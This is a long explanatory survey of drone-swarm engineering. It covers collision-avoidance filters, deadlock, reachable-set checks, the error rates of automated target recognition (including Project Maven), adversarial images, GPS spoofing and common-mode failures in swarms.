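| Distance from wall | Speed limit | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 13 m | 6 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 9 m | 4 m/s | 4 m/s |
| 5 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter leaves safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe command with the closest permitted one. For two drones, *h* can be the square of the distance between them minus the square of the minimum allowed distance, and each drone enforces part of the condition.

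If the drone starts in a safe position and always satisfies the condition, it provably stays safe. For a swarm, the proof also assumes that the software has the neighbours' exact positions, that the neighbours do their share of the avoiding, that the filter runs often enough, and that the motors can carry out at least one permitted command. A spoofed position breaks the first of these assumptions and invalidates the guarantee.

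A barrier for a real vehicle has to account for how hard the vehicle can brake. In the example, the drone has to start braking 9 metres from the wall, at 2 metres per second squared. With *γ* = 20 per second, it would not start until it was 1.2 metres away and would then have to brake at 80 metres per second squared, about eight times the acceleration of gravity. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, added each robot's stopping distance to its safety margin. They found that limited braking can still leave a shortfall in the barrier condition that adjusting the controller's penalties cannot remove, so they enlarged the margin further to cover it.

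*Old position data.* Mikołajczyk, Rostkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Where Delay Compensation Belongs in a Decentralized Mean-Field-Game Swarm*, simulated 25 to 100 drones that took turns on one radio channel. At 5 milliseconds a turn, a full round takes 125 milliseconds for 25 drones and half a second for 100. The filter kept the drones 70 centimetres apart, and they collided at 30, which left a margin of 40 centimetres for errors. The oldest position data that this margin can cover is

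maximum age = 0.4 m / relative speed

For two drones closing at 10 metres a second, this is just 40 milliseconds.

The main simulations had no collisions when a round took 125 milliseconds or less. Collisions rose steeply when rounds exceeded a limit of 125 to 175 milliseconds, depending on the size of the swarm. When Mikołajczyk and colleagues removed the delay but kept the measurement errors, even 100 drones did not collide, which is good evidence that old data caused the collisions. When each measurement error lasted a whole round, as it would with a real receiver, the limit for 100 drones fell to between 75 and 100 milliseconds.

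The swarm tolerated rounds 1.4 to 1.7 times as long when each drone predicted where its neighbours had moved since their last messages, assuming they kept a constant velocity. When rounds were short, prediction did harm because its errors were larger than those caused by the delay. Widening the safety margin instead of predicting caused more collisions where the drones crowded through a narrow gate.

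Delay matters less when drones have more time to react. *A Feasibility-Enhanced Control Barrier Function Method for Multi-UAV Collision Avoidance* (2026) tested 150 simulated drones with delays of 1 to 5 seconds. As the delay grew, the success rate fell from about 96% to just above 92% in two of the three scenarios. It fell much further in the third, where the drones flew directly at one another.

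Sometimes every command available to a filter breaks a condition. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) reports simulations in which all 720 runs had collisions without a filter and none did with one. Across all the experiments with the same controller, drones overlapped slightly in 5 of 21,088 runs. Each time, the filter had found no safe move and had chosen the least bad one. Four of the five happened in traffic jams among 150 or 300 drones, where a filter is most needed.

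### Filtering in flight or only in training

A filter that runs in flight can correct any command, including a bad one from a learned policy. However, it adds computation to every control cycle and requires the positions and shapes of obstacles. A drone with a few simple sensors may not have that information.

Chiu and colleagues used the barrier condition only in training. The simulator computed the safe command and subtracted points according to how far the policy's command differed from it. It subtracted more when a drone neared the edge of the safe set or got into a position with no safe command. The policy learned to avoid these penalties, but no filter corrected its commands in flight.

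All eight drones succeeded in 88% of straight crossings when collision penalties were applied only in the later part of training, but in only 37% when the penalties were applied from the start. This is probably because a policy that cannot yet fly a drone learns little from collision penalties.

The benefit of the penalties also depended on the critic used in training. With a critic that kept a memory of earlier observations, removing the penalties cut success in straight crossings from 88% to 33%. With a critic that had no memory, the policy succeeded in 76% of straight crossings, whether trained with or without the penalties. On crossing paths, its success rate was 34% with them and 30% without. The barrier condition can therefore help a great deal in training, but it may not help every policy.

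### Deadlock

A swarm can satisfy every safety condition and still fail because of deadlock, in which drones block one another and stop before reaching their goals. The safety conditions still hold because stopped drones do not collide.

*The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) proves that two robots with a simple barrier filter always deadlock if they meet exactly head-on and each robot's goal lies beyond the other robot. The filter selects the permitted command closest to the one requested. Both requests point straight ahead, so the filter slows the robots without turning them. They stop at the minimum distance, where each robot's pull towards its goal exactly balances the push from the filter, much as forces balance at a local minimum. Making one robot more aggressive does not prevent the deadlock.

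A small disturbance can free deadlocked robots, but Grover and colleagues warn that they may get stuck again. The team therefore designed controllers that provably free two or three robots, and tested the controllers on real ground robots. Larger groups are harder to analyse because the number of possible deadlocked arrangements grows very quickly with the number of robots.

Shared traffic rules don't always prevent deadlocks either. *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (2025) reports occasional deadlocks in simulations where robots followed such rules without exchanging messages. Deadlocks were more likely with symmetrical starting positions and certain obstacle shapes. Toumieh and Floreano acknowledge that their planner cannot resolve a deadlock between drones that enter a very narrow gap from opposite sides.

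Making every drone turn the same way can break the symmetry. In *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild*, Boldrer, Kamler and colleagues (2026) gave each drone a laser scanner to locate itself, map obstacles and detect the other drones. The drones send each other no radio messages. Each drone computes a safe region around itself and moves towards a point in that region that brings it closer to its goal. If it makes too little progress, the software swings its target by nearly 90 degrees, always to the same side. Two drones that meet head-on face opposite directions, so these turns move them apart.

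In the most cluttered simulations, drones using this method reached the goal in every run, while two earlier methods succeeded in at most 20% of runs. Boldrer and colleagues also flew three drones through a real forest without GPS. The flights show that a small group can coordinate without a radio network, but the drones have to detect one another, which is harder when dense foliage is between them.

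Another remedy is to centralise control briefly. In *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025), robots normally follow a learned policy. When some of them stop making progress, a planner computes a short joint plan for that group, which the robots carry out in sync before returning to the policy.

Rostomyan and colleagues set preferences in advance for which robot should give way, without fixing the order in which they cross. A central controller then makes the yielding robot accelerate less before the two come into conflict. They prove that deadlock cannot occur under certain conditions on the preferences and the robots' normal commands. The proof covers ground robots on straight corridors that meet at one junction, which is a much simpler setting than many drones flying through a wood.

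### Checking the next four seconds

The barrier condition restricts a drone's next command. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) tests a method that looks further ahead and assumes less about each drone's future path. It uses a reachable set, which contains all the positions and speeds a drone could have within a given time.

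Each drone uses its estimated position and speed, with an allowance for measurement error, to compute a box that should contain everywhere it could be in the next four seconds. It broadcasts this box twice a second. A drone that receives another's box compares it with its own. If the two overlap, the receiving drone brakes and hovers until the ground station sends an all-clear.

The box must be large enough to be safe but small enough to avoid false alarms. With a position error of 1.5 metres, even a stationary drone starts with a box 3 metres wide. The software first computes a rough, oversized box in a single four-second step, then uses smaller steps to shrink it. In one example, two drones' boxes overlapped after 1 millisecond of computing but not after 50, so the extra computing time removed a false alarm. On the real drones, the team allowed 5 milliseconds, after which the boxes hardly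 shrank further.

Collision-avoidance systems for airliners also predict conflicts, but Phillips and colleagues argue that they are unsuitable for swarms. These systems keep aircraft far apart, so drones in close formation would set off constant alarms.

The team made 140 outdoor flights, including six with a swarm of eight drones. Only 8% of the 330 papers they surveyed included any outdoor experiments. Each drone carried a cheap single-board computer and a low-power radio. To force collisions, the ground station ordered the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. The software detected all 140 impending collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance, and the drones stopped in time.

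Checking the next four seconds of flight for collisions took 500 to 520 milliseconds on average. Two drones closing at 10 metres a second get about 5 metres nearer to each other in that time. The broadcast took 300 to 500 milliseconds of each check, far more than the computing. By the team's estimate, the onboard computer could check almost 4,000 drones in each half-second cycle, but the radio network would fail long before the swarm got that large.

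Some delays were much longer than the averages. In the second phase of testing, the slowest broadcast each drone received took between 1.9 and 2.8 seconds to arrive. At the same closing speed, the drones would get 28 metres closer in 2.8 seconds. About 40% of messages never arrived.

Phillips and colleagues deal with lost messages by repeating them. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five arrives is

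1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

The five messages have to fit into the time before the collision. Their published formula for the longest safe interval between messages adds the broadcast delay to the four seconds, but the delay uses up some of that time, so it should be subtracted:

longest interval = (4 s − broadcast delay) / 4

With a delay of half a second, the longest acceptable interval between messages is 0.875 seconds, so the team's interval of 0.5 seconds is short enough. With a delay of 2.8 seconds, the limit drops to 0.3 seconds. Only three messages would then fit at the team's interval, and the chance that at least one arrives would fall to about 94%. Both calculations assume that messages are lost independently, so the real chance is lower if interference blocks several in a row.

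The 140 detections are strong evidence that the method works for the kind of conflict the team created, but they are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2%, and every test used the same manoeuvre. The response also suits quadcopters in open air better than other aircraft. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop and hover, and even a quadcopter may not be able to wait long, because hovering drains its battery.

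## Automated target recognition and its error rates

A trajectory planner avoids a tree and a missing walker in the same way, so a drone searching for the walker also needs recognition software that can tell them apart. Automated target recognition (ATR) is the military form of this software, and its classes include particular types of tank or ship. The same methods also have civil uses. *Bedrock Ocean Exploration Launches Onboard Automated Target Recognition with Real-Time Human Review* (2026), a company press release in Seapower Magazine, describes underwater survey vehicles that use onboard software to detect and classify seafloor debris while people review the results.

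### From sensor data to a track

Much of the published research uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR). The radar sends out pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite, and software combines the echoes from many points along its path into one image. SAR works at night and through cloud, but the images are grainy, and a small change in viewing angle can make a vehicle look quite different.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the classic design to Lincoln Laboratory, a US research centre that proposed it in 1993. With tracking added for moving objects, the chain is:

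1. **Detection** produces a list of places in the image that may contain an object. Lincoln Laboratory split this into a quick pass that discards empty ground and a slower one that removes false alarms caused by rocks, trees and other clutter.
2. **Classification** gives each of these places a label, such as "truck", and a confidence score.
3. **Tracking** links detections in successive images into a path, so that the output becomes "the same truck as a second ago, heading east".

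Each stage works only on what the previous one passes to it. If the detector misses a truck, the classifier never receives it. If the detector forwards a rock, an ordinary classifier still has to pick one of its listed classes and may label the rock a truck. If each of the three stages handles 90% of objects correctly and their errors are independent, the whole chain gets only about 73% right (0.9³).

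Tracking can correct some errors by filling in the frames where the detector missed an object. The first algorithms from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 to apply AI to drone video, examined every frame separately. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Maven, says in an interview that the markings flickered on and off as a result, and that analysts found them distracting and soon stopped using them (Hendrix, 2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*). A tracker that fills in missed frames would have steadied the display, but it can also keep a false detection on the screen.

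The methods used in the chain have changed several times. Early detectors were statistical, such as the constant false-alarm rate detector, which compares each pixel with the ground around it and adjusts its threshold so that false alarms stay equally likely on calm and cluttered ground. Even if the chance of a false alarm at each pixel is only one in a million, an image of 10,000 by 10,000 pixels produces about a hundred false alarms.

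Early classifiers compared each object with templates, which are stored radar images of known vehicles from known angles, and chose the closest match. From the 1990s researchers designed features by hand, such as the arrangement of a vehicle's strongest reflections, and trained simple classifiers on them. In the 2010s neural networks began to learn the features directly from images. Zhou and colleagues report that researchers are now building knowledge of radar physics back into the networks, because networks that learn from data alone perform badly in new conditions.

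### What the error rates measure

Suppose that a program labels every vehicle in a district as military or civilian. Four numbers describe how well it does:

- **Recall** is the share of the military vehicles that it flags. Radar engineers also call this the probability of detection.
- **Precision** is the share of its alerts that are right.
- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of the civilian vehicles that it wrongly flags.
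- **Accuracy** is the share of all its labels that are right.

Now suppose the district has 10,000 vehicles, of which 20 are military, and the program has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles and about 100 of the 9,980 civilian ones. Only 19 of the 119 alerts are right, so the precision is 16%.

Accuracy is close to useless as a measure when targets are rare. The program is still 99% accurate because it labels nearly all the civilian vehicles correctly, but a program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 99.8% accurate and find no targets.

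Precision depends as much on where people use the program as on the program itself:

| Military vehicles in 10,000 | False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 100 | 16% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 200 | 1% | 190 | 98 | 66% |
| 2,000 | 1% | 1,900 | 80 | 96% |

The same software is right 96% of the time near a large armoured force and 16% of the time in ordinary traffic. With a stricter threshold, it would raise fewer false alarms but usually miss more real targets.

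A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Running the 119 alerts through another program with the same error rates would leave about 18 correct alerts and one false alert. But a second drone with the same neural network would tend to make the same mistakes, so it is not an independent check.

A program is well **calibrated** if its confidence scores match how often it is right, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 article on the news site Defense One, describes a badly calibrated program. The US Air Force had trained an experimental program on images of a single missile from an oblique angle, then tested it with a different sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program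 reported 90% confidence but was right perhaps 25% of the time. Such overconfidence is more dangerous than low accuracy alone, because an operator who relies on the score has no warning that the program is failing.

Confidence scores can be miscalibrated if targets are rarer in the field than in the test set, even if the images look the same. On a test set that is half military and half civilian, 99% of the example program's alerts would be correct. If its developers set the confidence scores from that test, the program would report about 99% confidence for its alerts in the district, where only 16% would be correct.

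### Why benchmark scores run high

For about three decades the main benchmark for radar recognition has been MSTAR, a public set of images from two US military research agencies. It contains ten types of military vehicle, each in the centre of its image. In the standard test, developers train a network on images taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Networks now score about 99%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is close to saturated and may no longer reflect real conditions, but *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026), which aims to develop an assistant for radar analysts, calls it a "challenging benchmark".

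Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, tested what the high scores on the MSTAR benchmark depend on by blanking out the vehicles. A network that received only a thin frame of ground around each blank square identified the vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers have known since 2004 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, so a network can learn which patch of ground goes with which vehicle. The vehicle alone is also enough to score 98.5%, but the benchmark does not require a network to use it.

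A newer set, ATRNet-STAR, was meant to be harder. It has 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of scene, and one of its official tests trains a network on two simple scenes and tests it on three cluttered ones. Shaya trained networks on three versions of the images:

| What the network receives | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
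| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |

The network did better on new scenes when the background was removed, which is good evidence that the background misled it. But removing it recovered only 8 of the 74 points lost, so the background cannot be the whole explanation. The "vehicle only" images also kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels, while a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the square was still ground or shadow. The two simple scenes may also have given the network too little variety to learn from.

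Pretraining on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 of them, matched the ordinary network's 99.1% on MSTAR. With the vehicles removed, SARATR-X scored 79% and the ordinary network 73%, so SARATR-X had apparently learned to use the background better. On new scenes, it scored 16.8%. The official benchmark results put it slightly ahead of the ordinary network on new scenes, so the ranking seems to depend on how each team trained the networks. Both networks did badly in both sets of results.

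A change in viewing angle reduced accuracy similarly. Shaya trained networks on images from some angles and tested them on others, always with the same total number of training images. Networks trained on images from one angle scored 83% to 89% at that angle. Across all the combinations, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help, because it left fewer images at the angle closest to the test angle.

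In practice, a developer may have images of most vehicles from a given angle but none of a few. Recognition of those few is then worse than if the developer had no images of any vehicle from that angle. At a gap of 45 degrees, accuracy on the missing vehicles was 22% when every vehicle was missing and 9% when only a few were, because the network assigned most of their images to vehicles it had examples of. Adding to a library can therefore make errors more likely for the vehicles it still lacks. For example, if a local make of lorry is missing, the network could label it as a military vehicle.

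These percentages measure how well a network distinguishes 40 models of car, bus and lorry, which is harder than separating tanks from cars, so they do not predict the accuracy of a military system. Researchers call a difference between training conditions and conditions in use distribution shift, and the size of the fall in accuracy it causes does carry over to military systems.

Cameras have the same problem with light, weather and changes of sensor. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes a public test set with 75 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur and snow. Developers can use such sets to find weaknesses before a flight, but they cannot cover every condition a drone will meet.

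### Reported results from Project Maven

Published figures from military use are scarce and rarely come with a definition of what was measured. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report that the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy a week into its combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong.

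Both figures could be true. If a video shows 100 objects, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also marks 100 things that are not there, its recall is 80% and 56% of its detections are wrong. This would fit Manson's description of software "picking up everything". The same software once found a person hiding in bushes whom no human analyst had spotted.

The most widely quoted figures come from a 2024 report by Bloomberg. *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields* (York, 2024) cites them as showing that soldiers could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. Air Force Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data and puts Maven's rate in bad weather or poor visibility below 30%. Both articles rely on Bloomberg, so neither confirms the other. A commander also cannot work out from these figures how many alerts to trust,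 because they include neither a false-alarm rate nor a count of the vehicles present.

Manson's book gives another example of changed conditions. According to a review, *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded only 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models also had difficulty recognising Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. The drop in the Philippines resembles Shaya's result on new scenes, but the two countries differ in more than background colour, and nobody seems to have run a controlled test to separate the causes.

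Manson told Hendrix that spray on the lens of a small uncrewed boat sometimes stopped the software from tracking a ship. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which also draws on the book, reports that Maven's output in Ukraine was off by as much as 50 metres. In a town, an error of that size can place a correctly identified target at the house next door. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. This is one developer's estimate, but he has a commercial reason to give a higher one.

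Most of these numbers are from 2024 or earlier, and recognition software has improved since. The US agency responsible for Maven's image analysis has also introduced formal evaluation criteria. By 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them in Maven, according to MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says*. Accreditation is useful if the tests include the terrain, weather and sensors of the next mission, because a model that scored well under earlier conditions may do worse under new ones.

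### Deliberately altered images

Weather degrades images by accident, whereas an adversarial perturbation is a change designed to make a recognition program fail. The change is often too small for a person to notice.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, tested eight networks that scored between 96% and 99.7% on ordinary MSTAR images. On average, the networks mislabelled nearly four in five altered versions of images they had previously labelled correctly. The team then tried three defences on one network. The best, adding altered images to the training data, cut the attack's success rate from about 82% to 63%, and the other two made little difference. The same defence worked better against older attacks, but those still succeeded almost half the time.

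These results are stronger evidence of a weakness in the networks than of danger in the field. The researchers had full access to each network and altered the finished image on a computer. They acknowledge that making a real radar produce such an image remains difficult.

The threat to cameras is more practical, because printed patterns on an object can cause a detector to miss it. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence for detecting cars from a fixed camera above a street, with fewer than a thousand training images. Its method blanks out the background during part of the training and covers parts of the cars with random patterns, which pushes the network to rely on several features of the car itself. The detector's confidence stayed above 0.90 on ordinary images, and on images with adversarial patterns it was up to 0.32 higher than with the best earlier defences. Tests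 with real printed patterns confirmed the gain.

That is a worthwhile improvement, but how many fewer cars the detector misses depends on its confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, a gain of 0.32 is enough to detect a car that scored 0.3 but not one that scored 0.1. This was also the largest gain the team found, and it came from one camera and one class of object, whereas a moving drone gets views from many heights and angles.

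Defences can also be too large to run on a small aircraft, because networks trained to resist alterations often have to be bigger. In *ARMOR*, a separate project with the same name, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) compressed such networks for radar images to as little as an eighteenth of their original size while keeping most of their resistance. This makes onboard use more realistic, but it does not add to the protection a network already has.

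### Recognition and the decision to attack

Even a program that identified every object correctly would give a commander only part of the information needed to decide whether to attack. Correctly labelling a tank does not establish whether its crew has surrendered, whether the people beside it are medics, or how many families are sheltering in the building behind it. The laws of war, covered in a later section, protect civilians, as well as fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. A soldier can gain or lose that protection in seconds without any change in uniform or equipment.

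*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during a US raid in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, about 300 metres from the compound under attack. The ground commander then called in a strike, which killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, known as Barakat. He said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

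The detection was correct, since there was a vehicle. If Barakat's account is right, the error was inferring that the people inside were a threat. Higher recall would not have prevented that error and may have contributed to it, because without the detection the commander might not have known about the vehicle.

Sometimes the information needed to identify a target isn't in the image. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, a missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials. The building had stood inside a military compound until a wall separated the two some years earlier. Air Force Times relays reports that US forces took the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and that former military officials blamed people rather than AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick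 thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Maven's map marks schools, hospitals and other places that forces must not strike, according to *Maven, a System That Analyzes Satellite Data to Identify Targets*. These markings will be out of date if the records behind them are.

Developers could train software to recognise some signs of protected status, such as raised hands or a white flag. The classifier would have its own recall and false-alarm rate, and probably very few real examples to learn from. At a recall of 95% it would miss one surrender in twenty. The commander would still have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military value of the attack, a judgement that depends on the weapon, the time of day and the purpose of the operation.

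Better recognition can still help the people who make these judgements. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who believed the software could have prevented a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians. Kraus accepts that AI can save lives by spotting civilians people overlook, but points out that faster targeting may lead commanders to order more strikes. If the software halved the number of civilians killed per strike but the number of strikes tripled, civilian deaths would rise by half.

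## Faults, deception and failures that spread through a swarm

Decentralised swarms are commonly considered robust because no single drone is essential, and this argument is sound when a drone drops out. It is much weaker when a faulty drone stays in the swarm and keeps sending false data, or when every drone fails for the same reason. For example, drones that run the same recognition network tend to make the same mistakes.

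### Losing a drone

Tests on real robots support the argument that a swarm can keep working after losing members. In *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* (2024), aerial and ground robots formed a network with one robot as leader, and continued their mission after up to two-thirds of them had permanently failed. In simulations with 65 robots, the group reorganised itself even when the failed robots included the leader. The rest of the group stayed connected after losing a ground robot, but losing an aerial robot cut off some of the ground robots that depended on it.

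Learned policies can also cope with the loss of some robots. In example runs from *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), the remaining robots changed their routes and kept carrying items after others failed. The exploring drones described earlier similarly covered for a lost subgroup.

*Anticipating Degradation* (2025) simulated groups of 5, 10 and 20 robots collecting resources while the sensors and motors of 20% to 60% of them gradually failed. The groups coped unless too few working robots remained or the others depended on a failed one. Robots that got stuck in a corridor blocked working ones. Failures in open space sometimes helped, because they reduced traffic in the corridors.

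More drones also bring more failures if designers make each one smaller and cheaper. *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) compares one capable robot that never fails with groups of *n* simpler robots, whose failure rate is

*k*(*n*) = 0.1 × (1 − 1/*n*^*α*)

where *α* sets how fast reliability falls as the group grows. With *α* = 0.01, the rate for 1,000 robots is about 0.007, and they consistently outperform the single robot, while small groups eventually fall behind it. With *α* = 0.1, the rate is 0.05 and the robots fail much earlier. The case for numbers therefore depends on how reliable the cheaper drones are.

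A swarm's resilience also depends on whether its drones are interchangeable. *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that mixed swarms are more resilient than uniform ones, but notes that losing a specialist can remove a whole capability. If only one search drone carries a thermal camera, the swarm loses its night vision if that drone fails. A relay is easier to replace, because any drone with a suitable radio can take over.

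### Faulty drones that stay in the swarm

When a drone fails completely, it stops transmitting, and its neighbours' software can remove it from their plans. Partial failure is harder to deal with. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, cites a study by Winfield and Nembrini which found that a robot's partial failure caused a swarm more trouble than its total failure. If a drone's motors fail but its radio still works, it keeps broadcasting its position from the ground, and a rule that holds the flock together may keep the others hovering nearby.

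*Swarm Performance Indicators* (2023) proposes a way to measure this difference. In its worked example, a researcher simulates 25 delivery robots, one of them faulty, and compares their performance with that of 24 healthy robots. If the 24 do better, the faulty robot is doing active harm and removing it would help the swarm. The swarm tolerated two robots that could not pick up items and three that could not communicate, but it could not tolerate even one robot with another type of fault.

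A swarm must detect a fault before it can remove or reassign the faulty drone. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a design in which a monitor on each drone compares the drone's motion with set limits. If the propulsion falls short, the drone broadcasts that it is "degraded", and the swarm gives it an easier job, such as relaying messages from high up. If a drone's regular signals stop, the swarm drops it from the roster. This works for faults that the monitor can measure, but a drone with healthy motors and a wrong position estimate may pass every check.

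Faults that come and go are harder still. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) describes a method that detects data with a constant error added and switches to a backup communication path. The method assumes at least one fault-free path and a healthy leader. The paper leaves faults that affect many robots at once to future work.

### Failures that all the drones share

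Engineers call a failure that hits several units for the same reason a common-mode failure. Suppose that each of ten search drones has a 5% chance of failing during a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If the cause is a blind spot in software that they all run, all ten fail together 5% of the time. On average, half a drone fails per flight in both cases, but the risk to the mission is very different:

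| Drones the search needs | Mission fails, independent causes | Mission fails, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All 10 | 40% | 5% |
| At least 8 | 1.2% | 5% |
| At least 1 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Spare drones protect a search only against independent failures. Even if the search needs just one working drone, adding more doesn't help with a blind spot they all share. If each of ten drones has a 4% chance of failing independently, and there is a 1% chance that all ten fail together, the chance of losing all ten is almost exactly 1%, nearly all of it from the shared risk.

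Drones can also fail together from a cause outside their software. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) mentions a light show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. A decentralised swarm that relies on GPS would also be vulnerable to jamming.

Giving the drones different software does not guarantee that they will fail independently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that vote, cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that separately written versions of a program can fail together. It argues that designers should measure how often this happens instead of assuming independence. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) adds that different models can make the same error if they all receive the same faulty evidence. For example, ten different navigation programs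 would all go wrong if they used the same false GPS signal.

### One false position

Swarms also have a type of failure that single drones do not, in which false data from one member misleads healthy members. Suppose three drones search a strip 900 metres long. Each broadcasts its position, takes the ground nearer to it than to any other drone, and flies to the middle of it. They settle at 150, 450 and 750 metres, and each camera covers 150 metres on either side.

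Then a fault in the middle drone's GPS receiver adds 150 metres to its position. It broadcasts 600 instead of 450, and both neighbours move, although neither is faulty. After some more rounds, the broadcast positions return to 150, 450 and 750 and the search looks correct, but the middle drone is actually at 300 metres and no camera covers the ground between 450 and 600. If that drone had crashed, the gap would have been larger, but the other two could have adjusted for it.

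An attacker can cause the same error deliberately by spoofing, which means feeding a receiver false signals that it accepts as real. In *Breaking the Formation*, Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas simulated a swarm that divided up ground in this way and gave some drones false positions for a short time. From certain starting arrangements, the swarm took about three times as long to settle, and in the worst cases the drones flew about five times as far as usual. Sometimes they settled sooner than usual, but possibly in a worse arrangement. The final layout could leave areas that no drone was watching. Ranganathan and colleagues assumed that the spoofing had already succeeded against unprotected receivers, so their results do not show how likely spoofing is.

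False positions can also cause collisions. Yao and colleagues simulated drones flying to a destination around obstacles, and falsified one drone's position. That drone appeared too far away to its neighbours, so the rule that holds the formation together pulled a neighbour towards it. If the neighbour was passing an obstacle, this pull could outweigh the obstacle-avoidance rule and make the neighbour crash. The drone with the false position flew on undamaged, which makes the cause hard to trace.

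The team built a tool that searches simulated missions for such cases, and tested it on two algorithms. One was the set of flocking rules that Vásárhelyi and colleagues had flown on real drones. The other steers drones by potential fields. Neither had any collisions without interference. The improved version of the tool found a weakness in 60.2% of missions with the flocking rules and 86.5% with potential fields. Larger swarms were more exposed:

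| Drones | Flocking rules | Potential fields |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.5% | 68% |
| 10 | 53.5% | 93% |
| 15 | 88.5% | 98.5% |

The flocking rules prioritised keeping formation over avoiding obstacles, and drones hit the obstacle. The potential-field method prioritised avoidance, so drones sometimes stopped in front of an obstacle, blocked in by their neighbours, and another drone flew into them. The tool also counted a drone that stopped making progress as a failure.

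These percentages give the share of missions in which a thorough search, assuming detailed knowledge of the mission, found at least one harmful case, so they are not the odds that a real attack would succeed. The effect of swarm size is also partly due to crowding, because every swarm started in an area of the same size. A larger swarm also gives the search more combinations to try, with 20 ordered pairs of drones in a swarm of five and 210 in a swarm of fifteen. Even so, the results are strong evidence that adding drones does not by itself make a swarm safer. Yao and colleagues advise designers to plan formations carefully, especially for large swarms, and to allow for sensor errors when weighting competing rules.

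### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is keeping performance during a disturbance, and resilience is recovering after it. Suppose radio interference hits two search swarms that normally cover 100 cells a minute. Swarm A drops to 90 and never recovers, because its drones have drifted into a layout that was rare in its policy's training. Swarm B drops to 40 but returns to 100 as soon as the interference stops. On a 20-minute flight with one minute of interference at the start, A covers 1,800 cells and B covers 1,940. With five minutes of interference, A covers 1,800 and B covers 1,700.

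In *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) measured both properties in 82,620 experiments on simulated robotic hands, quadcopters, traffic lights and power grids. Of the 13 types of disturbance, six corrupted what agents observed, six altered their actions, and one changed physical conditions such as mass. To measure resilience, the team started a new run without the disturbance, from the state it had left the agents in, and recorded how well they did.

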